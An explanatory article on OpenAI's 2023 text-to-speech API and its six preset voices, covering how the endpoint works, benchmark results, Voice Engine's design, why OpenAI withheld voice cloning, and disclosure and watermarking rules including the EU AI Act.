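# OpenAI's 2023 text-to-speech API and its six preset voices

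## What did OpenAI release in November 2023, and how did it work?

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio, such as narrated articles or a voice assistant's answers. On 6 November 2023, at DevDay, its first conference for developers, OpenAI began selling access to two TTS models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd. Developers could choose among six preset voices: alloy, echo, fable, onyx, nova and shimmer. OpenAI had made these voices, and only OpenAI could replace them. Prices started at $0.015 per 1,000 characters of text.

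Both models ran on Voice Engine, a speech model OpenAI first developed in late 2022. Voice Engine can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, but the API did not let developers supply one. As of December 2026, tts-1 and tts-1-hd still work, though OpenAI plans to shut them down on 6 January 2027.

The speech models were a minor item at DevDay. OpenAI's announcement covered them in one short paragraph, well below GPT-4 Turbo, the new language model that led the event. On stage, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the speech "much more natural than anything else we've heard out there" and suggested language learning and voice assistance as uses, according to *OpenAI Launches TTS Models and APIs*, a report that week in the trade magazine Speech Technology.

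### One request, start to finish

An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules by which one program asks another for a service, in this case over the internet. An endpoint is an address within an API that does one particular job, and the job of OpenAI's speech endpoint is to receive text and return audio. A request needs only three things:

```
{
  "model": "tts-1",
  "voice": "nova",
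  "input": "The library closes at six this evening."
}
```

The developer's program sends these fields along with a secret key that identifies the account to bill. OpenAI's servers run the model and send back an audio file. Two optional settings control the file format, which is MP3 by default, and the speed, which can range from a quarter to four times the normal pace.

In *ospeak*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described a small tool he wrote on launch day to send text from the command line to the endpoint. He found speech at double speed fast but still understandable. He also used a single line of commands to have GPT-4 Turbo write a short speech about pelicans and pass it to the nova voice.

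At launch the endpoint could return MP3, Opus, AAC or FLAC. Opus suits streaming over the internet, and FLAC compresses audio without losing any data. OpenAI later added WAV and PCM, two uncompressed formats that the receiving program doesn't have to decode. The endpoint can also stream audio, sending it in pieces as they become ready, so playback can begin before the whole file exists.

A single request can hold at most 4,096 characters, according to OpenAI's reference page for the endpoint, *Create speech*. That is roughly 700 words of English, so longer text has to be split across several requests. Microsoft, which offers the same models to its cloud customers, gives the same limit in its catalog entry, *tts*.

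At 4,096 characters per request, a book of 500,000 characters needs at least 123 requests, and in practice a few more, because it makes sense to split the text at the ends of sentences. OpenAI's product page *TTS-1* lists a price per million characters of $15 for tts-1 and $30 for tts-1-hd, so the whole book costs $7.50 with tts-1 and $15 with tts-1-hd. Speed is hardly an obstacle. The lowest paid tier allows 500 requests a minute, and even the free tier, at three a minute, would get through 123 requests in 41 minutes.

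Joining the parts is harder. The request has no field for the preceding passage, so the model reads each part separately. The developer has to combine the audio files, and the reading may change audibly from one to the next.

There is no field for the language either, so the developer just sends text in the language wanted. OpenAI's original developer guide, *Text to speech*, lists 57 languages, from Afrikaans to Welsh. The list deserves some caution because OpenAI took it from Whisper, a separate speech-to-text model, and wrote only that the TTS model "generally follows" it. The guide also says that OpenAI had optimized the voices for English, and it gives no quality figures for any language.

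### What the more expensive model bought

OpenAI offered tts-1 for real-time use and tts-1-hd for cases where sound quality matters more than delay. According to OpenAI's guide, tts-1 is likely to produce more static in certain situations "due to the way the audio is generated", though some people on some devices may notice no difference. In *Feedback about tts-1-HD vs tts-1*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer replied that they could hear little difference. They added that the models do not produce identical audio twice from the same text, which makes a casual comparison hard.

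More careful listening tests date from 2026, when both models were old. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 TTS configurations. The researchers work at Hume AI, which makes its own speech models, so they have a stake in the results, but their raters did not know which system they were hearing. Each system produced three recordings of every prompt, and at least three people rated each recording, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

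Raters gave tts-1 and tts-1-hd the same score for voice identity, 3.46, although tts-1-hd cost twice as much. Voice identity measures whether a voice still sounds like the same person under emotion, physical strain or changes of register. The two leading models scored 3.53. tts-1 also reached the top five in three of the seven groups of tests, a respectable result for a model more than two years old, since some of the other systems had been released that spring. Ayllon and colleagues used only the alloy voice for OpenAI's models, so their results do not cover the other five voices.

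tts-1 ranks lower in public votes. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis plays people two recordings of the same text, without naming the systems, and asks which sounds more natural. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Its page on the model, *TTS-1 质量 Elo、速度与价格分析*, gives tts-1 a rating of 1091, while its *Speech Arena Leaderboard* puts the leader among 84 models at 1224. Both figures date from mid-2026, but from different days. On the conventional Elo scale, a gap of 133 points means that listeners would prefer the leader in about 68 of 100 direct comparisons. Kokoro, a small model that anyone can download, was rated only 25 points below tts-1 and cost $0.65 per million characters, compared with $15 for tts-1.

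Delay is the biggest weakness of tts-1, even though OpenAI sold it as the fast model. Gradium's *Time to First Audio* reports a March 2026 test of how long seven models took to deliver their first playable sound. Gradium sells one of the seven and ranked it first. tts-1 came last, with a median of 969 milliseconds, and one request in twenty took longer than 1,807 milliseconds. For comparison, people in conversation leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between turns.

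The test's design could have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because Gradium used a connection suited to live audio for the other companies' models and ordinary web requests for OpenAI's. But it also used ordinary requests for gpt-4o-mini-tts, a newer OpenAI model, which needed only 420 milliseconds. The comparison between the two OpenAI models therefore looks fair, and tts-1 took more than twice as long. The test can't show whether tts-1 was equally slow in 2023, since the hardware and the load on it may have changed.

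There is only one latency figure for tts-1-hd, and it is weaker evidence. Gradium (2026) reports that Coval, an independent company that continuously tests speech systems, measured 2,295 milliseconds to first audio in spring 2026. That figure can't be compared with Coval's current ones, because in June 2026 Coval changed its definition to count any silence at the start of a recording, and it has since stopped tracking tts-1-hd. The figure is consistent with OpenAI's advice that tts-1-hd is the slower of the two models.

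### How Voice Engine generates speech

At launch, OpenAI did not explain how any of this worked. It published a short explanation seven months later in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).

OpenAI first trained the model on recordings of speech paired with transcripts. From these pairs, the model learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and speaking style. It could therefore produce the same sentence as different kinds of speakers might say it.

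The second stage runs each time someone requests audio. The model needs the text to be spoken, a reference sample of about 15 seconds from the speaker it should imitate, and a transcript of that sample. OpenAI does not say why the model needs the transcript, but the transcript may show which sounds in the recording belong to which words, and so how the speaker pronounces them.

The model then produces the audio by diffusion, a method many image generators also use. It starts with random noise and removes it in stages, leaving speech close to how the person in the reference sample would say the new text. The random start probably explains why the same request gives slightly different audio each time, as the developer on the forum noticed.

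At no point does OpenAI retrain the model for a particular speaker. Many voice products rely on fine-tuning, which means further training on one person's recordings that changes the model's internal numbers, its weights. Voice Engine keeps the same weights for everyone. A formula makes the point compactly. If *a* is the audio, *t* the new text, *r* the reference sample and *w* the words in that sample, the model draws its output from a probability distribution

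*p*(*a* | *t*, *r*, *w*)

and a change of voice is a change of *r* and *w*, with *p* left alone. The voice is one of the inputs, much as the text is.

OpenAI has not published the model's size or its full architecture, including how many stages of noise removal it runs. It has disclosed little about the training data except that the data paired audio with transcripts. It has not said how many hours of audio it used, which languages the audio was in, or whose voices it included. OpenAI's staff tested an early prototype on a mix of public and private voice samples, but the company says it did not use the resulting audio to train the models in its products.

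OpenAI also hasn't explained how tts-1 and tts-1-hd differ. The static in the cheaper model, tts-1, could come from running fewer stages of noise removal to save time, but this is conjecture, and the two could just as well be separate networks.

### Six voices, fifteen seconds each

According to the same 2024 account, OpenAI worked with professional voice actors to record a 15-second sample for each of the six preset voices. The presets are therefore clones of the actors' voices. When a developer requests "nova", the model in effect imitates a short recording that OpenAI keeps.

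The use of 15-second samples surprised even Willison (2024), who had used the product from its first day. In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, a blog post that borrows the title of OpenAI's article, he wrote that he knew a short clip could yield a good clone, but had assumed that a company would build its flagship voices from much larger samples and fine-tuning, as he believed ElevenLabs did. He called it "pretty wild" to hire a professional actor for 15 seconds of audio. He compared the method to prompt engineering, in which users steer a language model through the text they type, without changing the model itself. He also noted that this comparison leaves out the vast, undocumented body of speech used to train the underlying model, without which 15 seconds would not be enough.

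The model could produce more than the six voices OpenAI offered, because adding one took only 15 seconds of audio and its transcript, with no new training run. In principle, the same software could have reproduced a developer's own voice or a stranger's. OpenAI limited developers to the six presets by accepting a name in the API's voice field but not a recording.

The actors' samples may also be related to a weakness that developers encountered early. OpenAI's original guide said there was no direct way to control the emotion in the audio. It said capital letters or grammar might influence the emotion, but OpenAI's own tests had given mixed results. Requests had fields for the text and the voice, but none for the manner of speaking. OpenAI later added a field for instructions such as "speak in a cheerful tone", but it works only with newer models, not with tts-1 or tts-1-hd.

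That makes the good scores for voice identity less impressive. Ayllon and colleagues caution that some systems keep a steady voice while barely attempting the laugh or scream that the test calls for. They do not name the systems, but a model that takes no direction about emotion is an obvious candidate, since a voice that varies little is easy to recognize.

OpenAI later added more voices. A change to its Python library on GitHub, which many developers use to reach the API, increased the permitted voices from six to nine by adding ash, coral and sage. At the time, the library's notes still listed tts-1 and tts-1-hd as the only speech models, and developers kept using those two names. This is what one would expect if a new voice is only a new sample, but OpenAI has not said how it made these three, and it could have updated the models without renaming them. OpenAI's current guide, *Text to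 speech*, lists 13 voices for the endpoint as a whole, but tts-1 and tts-1-hd still accept only those nine.

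## Why could developers not clone a voice?

OpenAI's stated reason is the risk of misuse, chiefly impersonation and fraud, but it did not give that reason when it launched the API. In *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), OpenAI listed the six preset voices without explaining why developers could not add their own. In its original developer guide, OpenAI answered the question of whether developers could copy their own voice with only: "No, this is not something we support." This wording comes from an unofficial copy of the guide saved in January 2025, so OpenAI may have added the question after the launch.

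OpenAI had explained its reasons on 25 September 2023, six weeks before DevDay, when it added spoken conversations to ChatGPT using the same speech model as the API. In *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), it warned that people could use such realistic voices to "impersonate public figures or commit fraud". It wrote that it was therefore using the technology for voice chat, with voices from actors it had worked with directly. Before it began selling the API without voice cloning, OpenAI was already letting a selected company, Spotify, clone podcasters' voices to test translating their podcasts into other languages.

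In June 2024, seven months after the API's launch, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to it. In its explanation of Voice Engine, OpenAI said the new risks had led it to launch ChatGPT's voices for one use only, and then called the TTS API "another limited release". This was the closest OpenAI came to explaining the API's restriction directly, but it had already made the safety argument in its September 2023 warning, before the API launched.

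OpenAI also knew early on how convincing the clones were, because it had been demonstrating them to policymakers since the summer of 2023. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, seems to have attended one such demonstration. In *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, she recalls reading a paragraph aloud at a small meeting and, moments later, hearing her own voice from the loudspeakers, saying things she had never said.

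### A preview instead of a release

OpenAI came close to offering developers voice cloning in early 2024 but postponed the launch. According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn't be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI planned to add Voice Engine to the API on 7 March under the name Custom Voices. It planned to admit 100 developers, whose apps had to offer a "social benefit" or use the technology in innovative and responsible ways. It had set prices of $15 and $30 per million tokens, the same amounts it charged per million characters for tts-1 and tts-1-hd.

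By then a cloned voice had already caused a political scandal. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January and had two finished recordings by 10:13. The acquaintance made them with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, and received $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls.

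The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the number that appeared on voters' phones, not for cloning the voice. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all the state charges, although he admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

OpenAI has not said whether the robocall changed its plans. On 29 March 2024, it presented Voice Engine to the public in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. It wrote that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year" and that it had decided to "preview but not widely release" the technology.

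A small group of partners had been testing cloning privately since late 2023. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system affiliated with Brown University, used it for a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. They rebuilt her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. Needing only 15 seconds of audio matters a great deal for a patient like her, who can no longer record new samples. Another partner, HeyGen, used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice and accent, so a French speaker's clone spoke English with a French accent.

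OpenAI required its partners to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, and it barred them from impersonating a person or organization without consent or a legal right. Partners also could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. This rule left the choice of voices to a few companies that OpenAI knew, and it ruled out ordinary cloning apps, even those where users cloned only their own voices. Partners had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and OpenAI watermarked the audio.

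OpenAI argued that any broad release of voice cloning, by any company, should come with two further safeguards: a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a "no-go voice list" that would detect and block new voices too similar to those of prominent people. The consent check would protect a private person whose voicemail greeting someone had copied, which the list would not. An impostor might fool the consent check, but the list would still protect someone like a president. In March 2024 OpenAI did not explain how either safeguard would work. When it allowed custom voices in December 2025, it required a consent recording, which serves as the consent check.

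OpenAI also asked others to prepare for widespread voice cloning. Its most concrete proposal was for banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Partly for this reason, Nover, in *That robot sounds just like you*, read the announcement as more of a warning than a product launch.

The preview was still running in the spring of 2025, a year after the announcement, with access limited to a short list of partners. OpenAI gave no date for a wider release. BGR reported that the company described a broader range of uses than before, including speech therapy, customer support, video game characters and AI avatars.

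### The same limit on GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, made it harder to enforce a limit to preset voices. Unlike tts-1, GPT-4o takes in speech directly, so every spoken question is also a sample of the speaker's voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model began to imitate the user without being asked. In one published clip, it blurts out "No!" and continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible messages, which users can send by accident when they cough or talk in a noisy car.

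OpenAI again allowed only preset voices. To enforce this, it trained the model on examples in which the ideal answer used the selected voice. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

OpenAI reported that the classifier had a recall of 1.0 both in English and in a sample of about 20 widely spoken languages, meaning that it caught essentially every wrong voice in the tests. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages, so four or five of every 100 alarms were false.

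These are good results, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI claims to catch only "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, a term it does not define. Precision also depends on how common wrong voices are in the test. If half of the English test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the normal conversations. If only one in 1,000 everyday conversations contained a wrong voice, the same classifier would raise about 40 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI has not published what share of its test conversations contained a wrong voice, so the actual rate could be quite different. It acknowledges that the system may cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

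In a blog note titled *8th August 2024*, Willison (2024) concluded that the underlying model could evidently produce almost any voice imaginable, and that OpenAI had locked this ability down. As with Voice Engine, OpenAI chose to restrict the product. It kept the restriction in October 2024, when it began selling developers live speech-to-speech conversation through its Realtime API, again with six preset voices.

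### Did withholding cloning make sense?

The restriction prevented scammers from directly impersonating people through OpenAI's API. A scammer could use tts-1 to read a script in the nova voice, but could not make it sound like the victim's daughter. If the API had allowed cloning from a 15-second sample, a scammer could have imitated almost anyone who had posted a video online.

OpenAI's size and low prices made the risk greater. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* repeats a TechCrunch estimate that Voice Engine would have cost about $1 per hour of speech. ElevenLabs charged $11 a month for 100,000 characters, or about two hours of speech. BGR also worried that ordinary users might clone a friend's voice for fun, and pointed to the many fake images people made once ChatGPT could generate convincing pictures.

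Andrew Grotto, a security researcher at Stanford University who had worked on cybersecurity policy for the Obama and Trump administrations, told Wright (2024) that OpenAI was right to wait "until more guardrails against abuse are in place". The Biden recordings had been made with ElevenLabs software two months earlier. *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI's Voice Engine*, the article that quotes Grotto, is therefore wrong to claim that existing platforms such as ElevenLabs could not recreate a real person's speech. OpenAI's restraint did not keep cloning off the market, because other software already offered it.

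The main weakness in the case for leaving out cloning is that a determined impersonator could get it from another company. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) that several startups already sold the technology when OpenAI announced its preview, some of them to the general public. Slator names ElevenLabs, Papercup, Deepdub and Respeecher. Cloning was also fairly cheap. Kramer paid only $150 for his recordings, including someone else's labor.

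Schaake, by contrast, thought OpenAI did not need a limited test to discover the dangers, which were already clear from the Biden call and from scams in which parents hear what sounds like their child asking for money. She wanted independent assessment of the technology and the same rules for every company, including those that would rather race ahead, because one company's caution protects people only if its competitors are cautious too.

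By 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was letting customers upload a short clip and use the cloned voice immediately, according to its *Custom Voices*. The feature is available across the United States except in Illinois, which has an unusually strict law on biometric data, including voiceprints. xAI does not give a reason for the exception, but the law is a plausible one. If so, Illinois law has limited xAI more than OpenAI's example has.

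The restriction also affected people who wanted to clone voices for good reasons. Someone losing their speech to an illness could benefit only if one of OpenAI's chosen partners served them. A podcaster could not use the API to clone their own voice, even though consent was not an issue. OpenAI could have distinguished these users from impostors by checking consent, but the API had no such check in 2023. Without one, leaving cloning out at launch was reasonable, but the case for doing so weakened with each year that OpenAI did not build the safeguard it had proposed.

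### Explanations from reporters

Some reporters suspected motives other than safety, but their explanations are conjecture. BGR suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year. OpenAI's remark about the election lends this some support, and such a motive could explain why the launch planned for March 2024 did not happen. It cannot explain the whole policy, because OpenAI had already left cloning out of the API in 2023 and kept the preview closed for months after the November 2024 election.

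The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Realtime API lets developers add realistic conversations to their apps* says OpenAI limited developers to preset voices because it wanted to avoid legal issues, but cites no one at the company. The guess is sensible, because a company that clones a voice without permission risks a lawsuit from the person it belongs to. Robocall rules are a less likely motive. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. But those restrictions apply to making calls, so they gave OpenAI little reason to withhold cloning from an app that narrates articles.

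OpenAI also seemed to want to make money from the technology. It had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on 19 March 2024, ten days before the announcement. The Associated Press took this as a sign that OpenAI was likely to enter the market for voice assistants and speech recognition. The application does not show that the safety concerns were insincere, but together with the plan for Custom Voices, it suggests that OpenAI saw cloning as a future product and was deciding when and to whom to release it.

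### What worried voice actors

Voice actors feared that others would use their voices without permission and that they would lose work to synthetic speech. The restriction on cloning addressed only the first fear. The second had already contributed to the 2023 actors' strike, in which dubbing was one of the concerns, according to Slator. According to TechSpot's *Voice actors raise more concerns over AI-generated counterparts*, those most at risk are actors at the start of their careers, who do a lot of lower-paid work such as corporate videos and background chatter.

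OpenAI left cloning out of the API, which prevented developers from copying these actors' voices with its software. Developers could still use nova or onyx for a corporate video instead of hiring an actor. The preset voices may even threaten entry-level jobs more than cloning does, because a client who needs a pleasant, anonymous narrator has no need to clone anyone.

Not all actors oppose cloning itself. *Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI* (O'Brien, 2024) describes actors who let video game studios clone their voices but do not want the clones to replace them. An AI copy of Andy Magee's voice, for example, speaks the lines of a Cockney goblin and a Scottish blacksmith. In *Synthetic/AI Voices*, the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) asks that such deals include appropriate payment, clear agreements on exclusivity, and either a time limit or the ability to opt out. Fox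 (2026), in *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting*, reports that Friedlander still expected disruption in 2026 but did not think that AI would end human performance.

OpenAI met part of these demands for the actors behind ChatGPT's five voices. It wrote in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) that it paid them "above top-of-market rates" and would keep doing so for as long as it used their voices. The promise did not cover the six voices in the API.

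### The dispute over Sky

OpenAI published that account because of a complaint about Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices. The others were Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper, and none of the five was among the API's original six. In May 2024, after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her. Johansson had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, and Sam Altman had posted the word "her" on X on the day of the demonstration. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023 and that she had declined (Grantham-Philips, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'*).

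OpenAI stopped using Sky on 19 May 2024 but denied copying Johansson's voice. By OpenAI's account, its casting team issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions. The five chosen actors recorded their voices in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, when he proposed that she become a sixth voice, alongside Sky and the other four. He contacted her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration.

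The Washington Post found evidence for this account in documents, recordings and interviews. Its report, which appeared as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* in The Spokesman-Review, concludes that OpenAI hired the Sky actor months before Altman approached Johansson. The actor's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The actor's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in recordings of her first voice test.

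This evidence makes deliberate cloning very unlikely, but it did not remove the legal risk. In the 1980s, the singer Bette Midler declined to let Ford use her voice in its advertisements. Ford hired an impersonator, and a US appeals court sided with Midler. A company can therefore face a claim over a voice it never recorded or cloned. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. He thought Altman's post and his repeated approaches to her counted against OpenAI. However, the Sky actor was using her own voice, while Ford's impersonator deliberately imitated Midler.

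Preset voices had an advantage for OpenAI because it knew who the speakers were and had their consent. The Sky dispute showed that a third person could still object to the resulting voice. The no-go voice list that OpenAI had proposed two months earlier would have needed a threshold for how similar two voices could be. A threshold strict enough to reject Sky would also have prevented the actor who voiced Sky from licensing her natural voice.

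## What did listeners have to be told?

Developers had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI stated this rule near the top of its original guide to the API and attributed it to its usage policies. The endpoint returned only the requested speech, so developers had to provide the notice themselves.

OpenAI repeated this requirement in the guide's answer to a question about who owns the audio. OpenAI wrote that whoever generates the audio owns it but must still tell end users that they are not hearing a real person. By August 2026, OpenAI had removed the questions and answers from the guide but kept the requirement.

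The guide did not define "end users", which matters when a developer's customers have their own audiences. If an app turns newsletters into podcasts, for example, the newsletter's author uses the app but the subscribers listen, and the developer may have no contact with them. OpenAI's wording about people hearing the audio suggests that it meant to include the subscribers. The developer would then have to build the notice into the podcast or require the author to give it.

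### What counted as clear

OpenAI gave no sample wording and did not specify where the notice should go. A developer asked for details on OpenAI's forum, in *Where is the Usage Policy for AI Voiceovers?* Someone replied that the notice should be one that "no user could reasonably miss or misunderstand". They said an asterisk pointing to fine print would not be clear, and that "AI powered voiceover" displayed prominently on the service's main page would be clearer.

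That standard comes from OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which mainly concerns people who post or publish text from its models. OpenAI did not write it for synthetic speech, but it is a reasonable guide to what the company meant by "clear".

For an article read aloud on a website, a label such as "Read by an AI-generated voice" beside the play button would probably be enough. A general notice that the site uses AI would be weaker, because readers might think it referred to the article's text. If the site also publishes the reading as a podcast, the label won't accompany the audio, so the recording needs a spoken notice.

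An automated phone call has no screen, so the notice has to be spoken and should come first. "This is an automated call" is not quite enough, because an automated call can also play a recording of a person. A garage's call could open with "Hello, you are hearing an AI-generated voice calling for Hill Street Garage." Generating that sentence with tts-1 costs about a tenth of a cent.

### The policies behind the rule

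The usage policies never matched the guide exactly. The February 2023 version was apparently in force when the API launched that November, since the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists no other revision until January 2024. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) had no rule on synthetic voices, but it required automated systems, including chatbots, to disclose to users that they were interacting with AI. Consumer-facing products that generated or summarized news also needed a disclaimer about AI and its limitations.

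The duty for automated systems fits a phone agent that answers questions, but it fits a narrated article less well because someone who presses play and listens is hardly interacting with an AI system. OpenAI's terms of use from March 2023 also barred customers from presenting output as human-generated when it was not (OpenAI, 2023), but this ban did not itself require disclosure. A website that credited its narration to a fictional "Emma" would have broken it, while one that said nothing about the narrator might not have, although the guide's rule covered both.

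In January 2024, OpenAI kept the disclosure requirement for automated systems but added an exception for when the use of AI was "obvious from the context". The developer on the forum had found this version and was right that it did not mention voiceovers. The guide had no such exception. Because the speech sounded so natural, the exception would rarely have helped a developer unless something else made the use of AI obvious.

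The general disclosure duty had disappeared by 29 October 2025, when OpenAI introduced one set of policies for all its products. *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and using a person's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The current version, in force since 20 November 2026, keeps both prohibitions and does not restore the general duty. OpenAI's summary of the latest changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not mention disclosure or voices.

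As late as August 2026, OpenAI's guide cited a disclosure requirement that was no longer in the policies. A developer who passes off nova as a human narrator still risks breaking the ban on deceit. It is less clear whether a developer who simply says nothing about the voice would break the policies, although the guide shows that OpenAI expects disclosure.

OpenAI has since added a similar rule to another guide. In October 2026, OpenAI told developers who create voices from a written description to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated and to preserve any watermarks. That rule does not apply to tts-1, which cannot use such voices.

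### Were the preset voices watermarked?

Listeners cannot hear a watermark, so someone has to run the file through a detector to find it. This can help a newsroom or an online platform trace a suspicious recording, but it does not help someone answering a phone call.

OpenAI announced a watermark for Voice Engine in March 2024 but never clearly stated whether it covered the six preset voices. It described watermarking "to trace the origin of any audio generated by Voice Engine". Taken literally, that includes the preset voices, which run on Voice Engine, but the sentence appears in a passage about the partners who were testing voice cloning.

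Two later posts point towards the narrower reading. In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had built watermarking into "our custom voice model", then in limited preview. A month later, in its explanation of how Voice Engine works, it described the six preset voices in one passage and mentioned watermarking only in another, about the partners. OpenAI did not say in any of the three posts that audio in the preset voices was watermarked.

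OpenAI also gave no error rates for the audio watermark. In the May 2024 post, it did give them for a separate classifier for images from its DALL·E 3 model. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognized about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. Without similar figures for audio, outsiders could not judge how reliably OpenAI would recognize speech from its own models.

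OpenAI expanded audio watermarking in its API on 31 July 2026. An update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that "supported audio" from ChatGPT and the API now carries SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. It does not list the supported models. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) names GPT-Live, a newer family of models for spoken conversation, but not tts-1 or tts-1-hd.

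OpenAI's other pages do not settle the question. *EU AI Act*, a guidance page for customers, states without exceptions that image and audio outputs come with provenance signals, or marks that help identify where a file came from. But *Content provenance*, a developer guide, warns that some OpenAI output has no supported signal and gives older models as one possible reason.

Developers can check whether tts-1 watermarks its audio by generating a clip and uploading it to OpenAI's public verification page. If the tool finds a watermark, the result is conclusive for that clip. If it finds none in a fresh, unedited file of reasonable length, the model probably does not add one.

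### Robocalls in the United States

US law on robocalls focuses more on consent than on disclosure. In February 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing robocall restrictions covered AI-generated voices, though Slator overstated the ruling by reporting that it made such voices illegal in robocalls. The restrictions generally allow a call if the recipient has agreed to it beforehand, and they require the caller to identify the business responsible.

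OpenAI's rule required callers to say that a voice was AI-generated, but not to get the recipient's consent to the call. The FCC's ruling did not require an AI notice. A US garage using nova to remind customers about inspections generally needed their consent and its own name in the message to satisfy the FCC, and an AI notice to satisfy OpenAI.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

EU law now requires both disclosure and marking, though not from the same companies or in every case. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains four transparency duties, two for providers and two for deployers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system professionally.

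A company that builds a phone agent on tts-1 and sells it under its own brand is probably the provider of that agent, even though OpenAI made the speech model. A garage that uses the agent to call customers is a deployer. Three of the four duties can affect synthetic speech. The table applies them using the explanations in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

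| Duty | Who must act | Article read aloud by nova | Phone agent that converses as nova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | No, since there is no two-way exchange | Yes, from the start, unless it is obvious |
| Mark the audio so that software can detect its origin | Provider | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose a deepfake | Deployer | Depends on the context | Depends on the context |

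The first duty applies only to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, so a call that just plays a recorded message would probably fall outside it, although OpenAI's own rule would still apply. DLA Piper lists voice assistants among the systems the duty covers.

The third duty is harder to apply to preset voices. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission also counts people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic preset voice may meet the first part of the test even if the narrator is anonymous. Whether it falsely appears authentic depends on what the audience expects. Listeners have arguably been misled if they believe that a journalist recorded an article, but not if they are using an app known for synthetic narration.

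Where the third duty applies, the deployer must disclose the deepfake no later than the first time someone encounters it, in a form people can notice without special tools. A watermark is not enough, but a spoken notice at the start of the recording would be, as would a visible label if listeners see it before they press play.

The duty to mark audio started later for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, whose providers had until 2 December to comply. A service built on tts-1 before August could face the duty for about five weeks, until OpenAI shuts the model down in January. If tts-1 does not add a watermark, the company offering that service may have to add its own mark or switch to another model. OpenAI tells customers that they are responsible for meeting their own legal obligations. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

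### Once the file had left the app

OpenAI's disclosure rule could have little effect once an audio file had left the developer's app. The rule bound OpenAI's customer but not other people who downloaded the MP3 and posted it elsewhere, and a label shown beside the audio in the app would not be part of the file. OpenAI acknowledges this general problem in *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe*, where it writes that labels "can fail to travel across platforms".

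A notice spoken within the recording offered better protection than a label on a page, because it would stay with the file if someone shared it carelessly or without knowing its origin. It would not stop a person who wanted to deceive others, because anyone with basic audio software can cut out the first few seconds.

OpenAI also had limited means of enforcing the rule. Under its 2023 policies, it could ask a developer to change a product, and could suspend or close the account after repeated or serious violations. But it had to learn of the violation first. An API request includes the text and the choice of voice, but not the web page where the audio will appear or the label next to it. Even a spoken notice could come from a separate recording that OpenAI never receives.

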